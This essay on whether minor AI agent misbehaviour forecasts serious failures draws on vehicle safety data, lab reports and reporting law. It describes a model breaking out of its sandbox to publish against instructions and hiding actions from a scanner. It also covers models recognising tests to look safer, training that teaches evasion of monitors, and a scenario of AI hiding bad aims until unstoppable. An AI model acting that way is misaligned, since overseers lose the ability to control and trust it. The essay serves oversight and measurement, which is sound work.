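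## What does the vehicle record imply for using minor AI misbehaviour as a warning?

Waymo's engineers found their school-bus fault by counting one narrow kind of event, and AI developers can sometimes find faults the same way. Agents are easier to study than robotaxis in some ways but much harder in others.

| What a forecaster needs | Driverless cars | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Miles, which are imperfect but comparable | No agreed unit, since a task may take seconds or days |
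| Stable kinds of event | Crash types that police have used for decades | No agreed list, and new tools create new kinds |
| Escalation probability | Nobody can rerun a near miss, but a given impact injures people about equally whoever is driving | Developers can rerun the moment before, but the harm depends on what the agent can reach |
| Software updates | Frequent, but the task is still driving | Frequent, and a new model may attempt things the old one could not |
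| Reporting rules | Cover collisions as slight as a bump into a tree stump | Cover mainly incidents in which someone has already come to harm |

The most basic problem is missing data on exposure. OpenAI disclosed nine misalignment incidents in September 2026, according to Last Week in AI (2026). To judge whether nine is a lot, an outsider would need to know how many tasks the models ran and how often they had a chance to misbehave. The British test of Mythos 5 is easier to interpret because Anthropic reports that nine of the 43 runs included unsanctioned actions. The true rate for that exercise probably lies between 11% and 35%.

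For agents, the number of recorded incidents also depends on how hard people look. A crash usually leaves a damaged car and somebody who complains, but an agent's misbehaviour may leave only a few lines in a transcript. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three break-ins but missed a fourth because it had skipped some transcripts with internet access. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, using simple software to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access for Claude to review. A better monitor would find more events in the same transcripts, so upgrading it changes the reporting threshold, just as NHTSA's $1,000 rule did.

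### How a falling count can mislead

An update to a robotaxi's software leaves the car's weight and top speed unchanged, but an AI agent's next version may be able to do much more than the current one. In the escalation model, that added capability raises P, the average chance that a minor event becomes serious, even if N, the number of minor events, falls.

For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox. A new model, built to work alone for long periods, often kept trying when it reached the same kind of limit. In one case it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then got past the restriction so that it could post a result publicly, although it had been told to share the result only inside the company.

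Broader permissions also raise P, the escalation probability. Giving an agent administrator rights, or no longer requiring a person to approve its actions, is like taking the test driver out of Pony.ai's car. Agents are usually given more permissions because they have behaved well, so a low count of minor events can itself lead to a higher P.

Test results can also improve without any change in behaviour outside the test, if a model recognises that it is being tested. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Its engineers wrote that code deliberately, but a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warned in March that test recognition might have weakened Anthropic's alignment results for Claude Opus 4.6, and noted that the company's assessment had missed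 some low-severity misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

The effect on a measured rate can be large. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share r of real tasks, recognises a share a of tests, and never misbehaves in the tests it recognises. The measured rate is then

r × (1 − a)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real interactions but never when it recognises a test. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 20% to 80% between versions, the measured rate falls from 1.6% to 0.4%. The developer would record a 75% improvement although real users were no better off. Dividing the measured rate by the share of tests that go unrecognised would correct this, but nobody can measure that share reliably, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Tests can also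 overstate misbehaviour. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, models behaved worse when they concluded that their surroundings were simulated.

Training against a visible fault can remove the warning sign without fixing the cause, much as Uber's one-second delay did. If a monitor's flags lower a model's score in training, the training reinforces whatever avoids flags, whether that is better behaviour or misbehaviour the monitor misses. The number of flags is the number of events multiplied by the chance that the monitor catches each one, so a 90% fall in flags could come from fewer events or from worse detection.

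A model's written reasoning is especially vulnerable because monitors depend on it heavily. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, notes a disclosure that Anthropic had exposed this reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". If grading teaches a model to write more acceptable reasons, its reasoning becomes a worse indicator, even if no one meant to train the reasoning.

Training can fix the cause of misbehaviour, however. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. It also reports that better scores on tests built from real incidents were associated with safer behaviour once the model was back in use. These results suggest that not every fix is cosmetic, though OpenAI designed the tests and judged the results itself.

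Finally, many copies of a model can fail at once. Waymo's fleet also shares its software, but a popular AI model may be working for thousands of companies in the same hour, and a hostile instruction that spreads by email could reach all of them. This weakens the evidence from a clean record. If any two runs have a correlation ρ, then m runs carry about as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 10,000 clean runs and a ρ of only 0.01, that is 99 runs, and the rule-of-three bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 3%.

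Agents can also affect one another. Before OpenAI took down its model's unauthorised post, several people working on the same public benchmark had seen it, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 built on the posted result in its own entry. This reuse was harmless, but bad code could spread the same way.

### Will small failures come first?

All these problems assume that a dangerous model would produce some minor events. People who favour gradual release and those who think it gives false comfort disagree mainly about whether this is true.

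OpenAI argues for gradual release in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to think that artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people at most intellectual work, would arrive in one leap. It therefore treated weak systems with exaggerated caution and at first withheld its GPT-2 model. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so developers can learn from each one's failures how to make the next one safe. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* similarly argues that progress has been more gradual than some people feared, and that researchers need not get alignment right on the first attempt.

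The long-running model is the best example of this working. OpenAI gave it to a limited group of its own staff, discovered failures that its tests had missed, and paused access. It built new tests from those failures and a monitor that reviews whole sessions, because individually acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. OpenAI then restored access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later.

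That is a short period with few users, so the absence of serious circumvention is weak evidence. The method also depended on the failures being visible and on somebody being willing to pause. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, doubts that willingness. He argued that OpenAI's reasoning favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A developer can accept that release teaches useful lessons and still require good evidence of safety before releasing a model.

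Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone, doubt that minor misbehaviour would precede serious failure. If a system had aims that its developers would forbid, and knew that they were watching, small acts of disobedience would gain it little and invite correction, so it would do better to behave well until nobody could stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that remedies tested on weak systems may fail on much stronger ones, when a failure might leave nobody able to try again.

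An invented example shows how much a clean record should reassure someone who takes both views seriously.

| Kind of system | Probability beforehand | Chance of a clean record | Probability after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable aims | 90% | 100% | 97.6% |
| Bad aims, pursued carelessly | 8% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Bad aims, hidden until it can succeed | 2% | 90% | 2.0% |

A record of good behaviour is valuable because it lowers the probability of bad aims from 10% to 2.4%. But nearly all of that reduction comes from ruling out careless systems, and the probability of a hidden threat hardly changes. Anyone who starts by giving a hidden threat a 20% probability instead of 2% will still be worried after years of good behaviour. OpenAI and its critics disagree mainly about that starting figure and how fast it should rise as models become more capable.

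The evidence from 2026 favours OpenAI's view of current models, which misbehaved often but mostly openly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four break-ins, and when OpenAI's long-running model evaded a security scanner, it told the user what it was doing. This is also consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's view, because they would expect weak systems to fail visibly. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

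METR's reviews give a reason to take that concession seriously. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was light and relied solely on the company's internal report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also rested partly on the models' limited abilities.

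A car that cannot exceed 5 mph will rarely kill anyone, however badly it steers, so its safety record is little evidence of how well it steers. If METR is right, the same is true of the agents' record, which will stop being reassuring as they improve. That may happen soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research, although it too considered catastrophic risk low. Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Part of Anthropic's argument is that earlier Claude models turned out not to have severe hidden misalignment, but it lists sudden changes in abilities and tendencies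 as a limitation.

### What to record

A developer could avoid many of the mistakes in the vehicle data by recording six things.

| What to record | For an AI agent | Why the vehicle record suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | Each time an agent met a restriction or found a credential, whether or not it misbehaved, and how many transcripts somebody searched | California collects hard braking on fast roads but miles on all roads |
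| Mechanism | What produced the act, such as a forgotten instruction or an excuse that the setting was simulated | Waymo's school-bus passes had at least two causes |
| Potential severity | The worst plausible result given the agent's access, graded by someone who does not know the outcome | Mining events that hurt nobody predicted deaths better than ordinary injuries did |
| Fixed threshold | One written rule and one monitor, with both old and new applied to the same transcripts when either changes | California ended its disengagement reports with no overlap |
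| Version | The model, its instructions, its tools and its permissions | Waymo's bus fault came in with one software release |
| Held-out indicators | Measures that nobody uses to train models or choose between them | Uber's delay would have lowered hard braking without curing the false alarms |

The reasons for minor misbehaviour matter because the causes of a serious event may be known before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both in earlier system cards. Diagnosing every event would take too long, so a developer could investigate all events with high potential severity and a random sample of the rest.

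Potential severity is the most subjective entry. Two people should grade each sampled event separately, and the developer should publish how often they agree.

Held-out indicators are the hardest to maintain. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on an indicator, it has optimised for that indicator, even though the indicator was never used in training. An outside body could keep some of the measures private and report the results only after release. But the developer would then learn about problems late, and once it had used a result to fix the next model, the outside body would need a new measure.

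### A worked example

Suppose a company runs a million tasks with Version A of an agent and another million with Version B, which works for longer on each task and has wider permissions. All the figures are invented.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| False reports of finished work | 1,000 | 400 |
| Chance that each becomes serious | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Restrictions the agent met | 20,000 | 60,000 |
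| Restrictions it worked around | 200 | 300 |
| Chance that each workaround becomes serious | 0.5% | 4% |
| Total minor events | 1,200 | 700 |
| Expected serious events | 1.1 | 12 |
| Decoy credentials used, out of 5,000 planted | 10 | 25 |

Total minor events fall by 42% in Version B, while expected serious events rise elevenfold. The rate of workarounds per restriction also halves, from 1% to 0.5%, but Version B meets three times as many restrictions, and each workaround is eight times as likely to become serious. Expected serious events from workarounds therefore rise by a factor of 3 × ½ × 8, or 12.

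To estimate the escalation probabilities, the company restarts Version B 50 times from each of its 300 workarounds. Of these 15,000 replays, 600 (4%) end in a severe act. The estimate is less precise than 15,000 replays would suggest, because the replays start from only 300 situations and a few of those may produce most of the severe acts. The model might also behave differently if it recognises that a replay is a simulation.

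Replays can also separate the causes of the increase. When the company repeats them with Version B but Version A's permissions, only 1% escalate. The wider permissions therefore quadrupled the escalation probability, and the new model doubled it. Withdrawing the added permissions would cut expected serious events from 12 to about 3 without any retraining.

The held-out indicator is the use of decoy credentials, which are fake passwords that the company plants where an agent might come across them. The company never trains on whether the agent uses them. Version B uses them 2.5 times as often as Version A (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.2), even though it works around ordinary restrictions less often. Training may have taught it to avoid workarounds that monitors flag without changing the underlying tendency, or Version B may just be better at finding passwords. The company could check by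 comparing how often each version opened the files that contained the fake passwords.

The scheme does not estimate u, the serious failures that come without an earlier minor one. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, these will be the most important kind, and the figure of 12 will be too low no matter how carefully the company counts.

### What current rules collect

Current law would collect almost none of this. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

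- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

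Only the deception category can include a near miss. On a plain reading, the law would not have required a report of any of the break-ins described earlier, since they caused no known deaths or injuries and the models did not deceive their developers to escape control. In the British test, Mythos 5 deceived a stranger rather than its developer. OpenAI's model came closer to meeting the deception criteria because it disguised its actions from a scanner, but OpenAI would have to decide whether that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. In the worked example, the company would have nothing to report for either version unless one of the expected serious events happened.

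The reports also contain little detail. A developer must give the incident's date, describe it briefly, explain why it qualifies, and say whether it involved internal use. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not require developers to report the model's version, its permissions or any measure of exposure. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months, but they choose what to assess.

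Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an anonymised, combined summary each year. If a summary shows no incidents, readers won't know whether the models were safe, whether developers searched properly, or whether the definitions excluded everything that happened.

The European Union's AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must track them and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These incidents include a single death or serious injury, serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A break-in that exposed personal data might qualify under the last category. But the harm must already have occurred, so an agent coming within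 one step of shutting down a hospital would not count.

The federal vehicle rules set a much lower threshold for reporting, although they also leave out near misses. For AI, incident tracking would help, as METR recommended in its 2025 review. METR (2026) also found periodic assessment of a whole company more promising than assessment of a single model at its release. A periodic review could follow minor events across versions and include agents that a company uses only internally.

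A legal duty to report near misses would have a drawback, because publishing a count rewards companies for lowering it. Aviation partly avoids this problem by having NASA, which cannot punish anyone, collect confidential reports of close calls from pilots and controllers. An AI regulator could likewise keep descriptions of individual events confidential and publish only how many events of each kind occurred, and out of how many opportunities, for each model version. Companies could still improve their figures by narrowing their definitions, so the regulator would need the right to run its own monitor on a sample of the transcripts.
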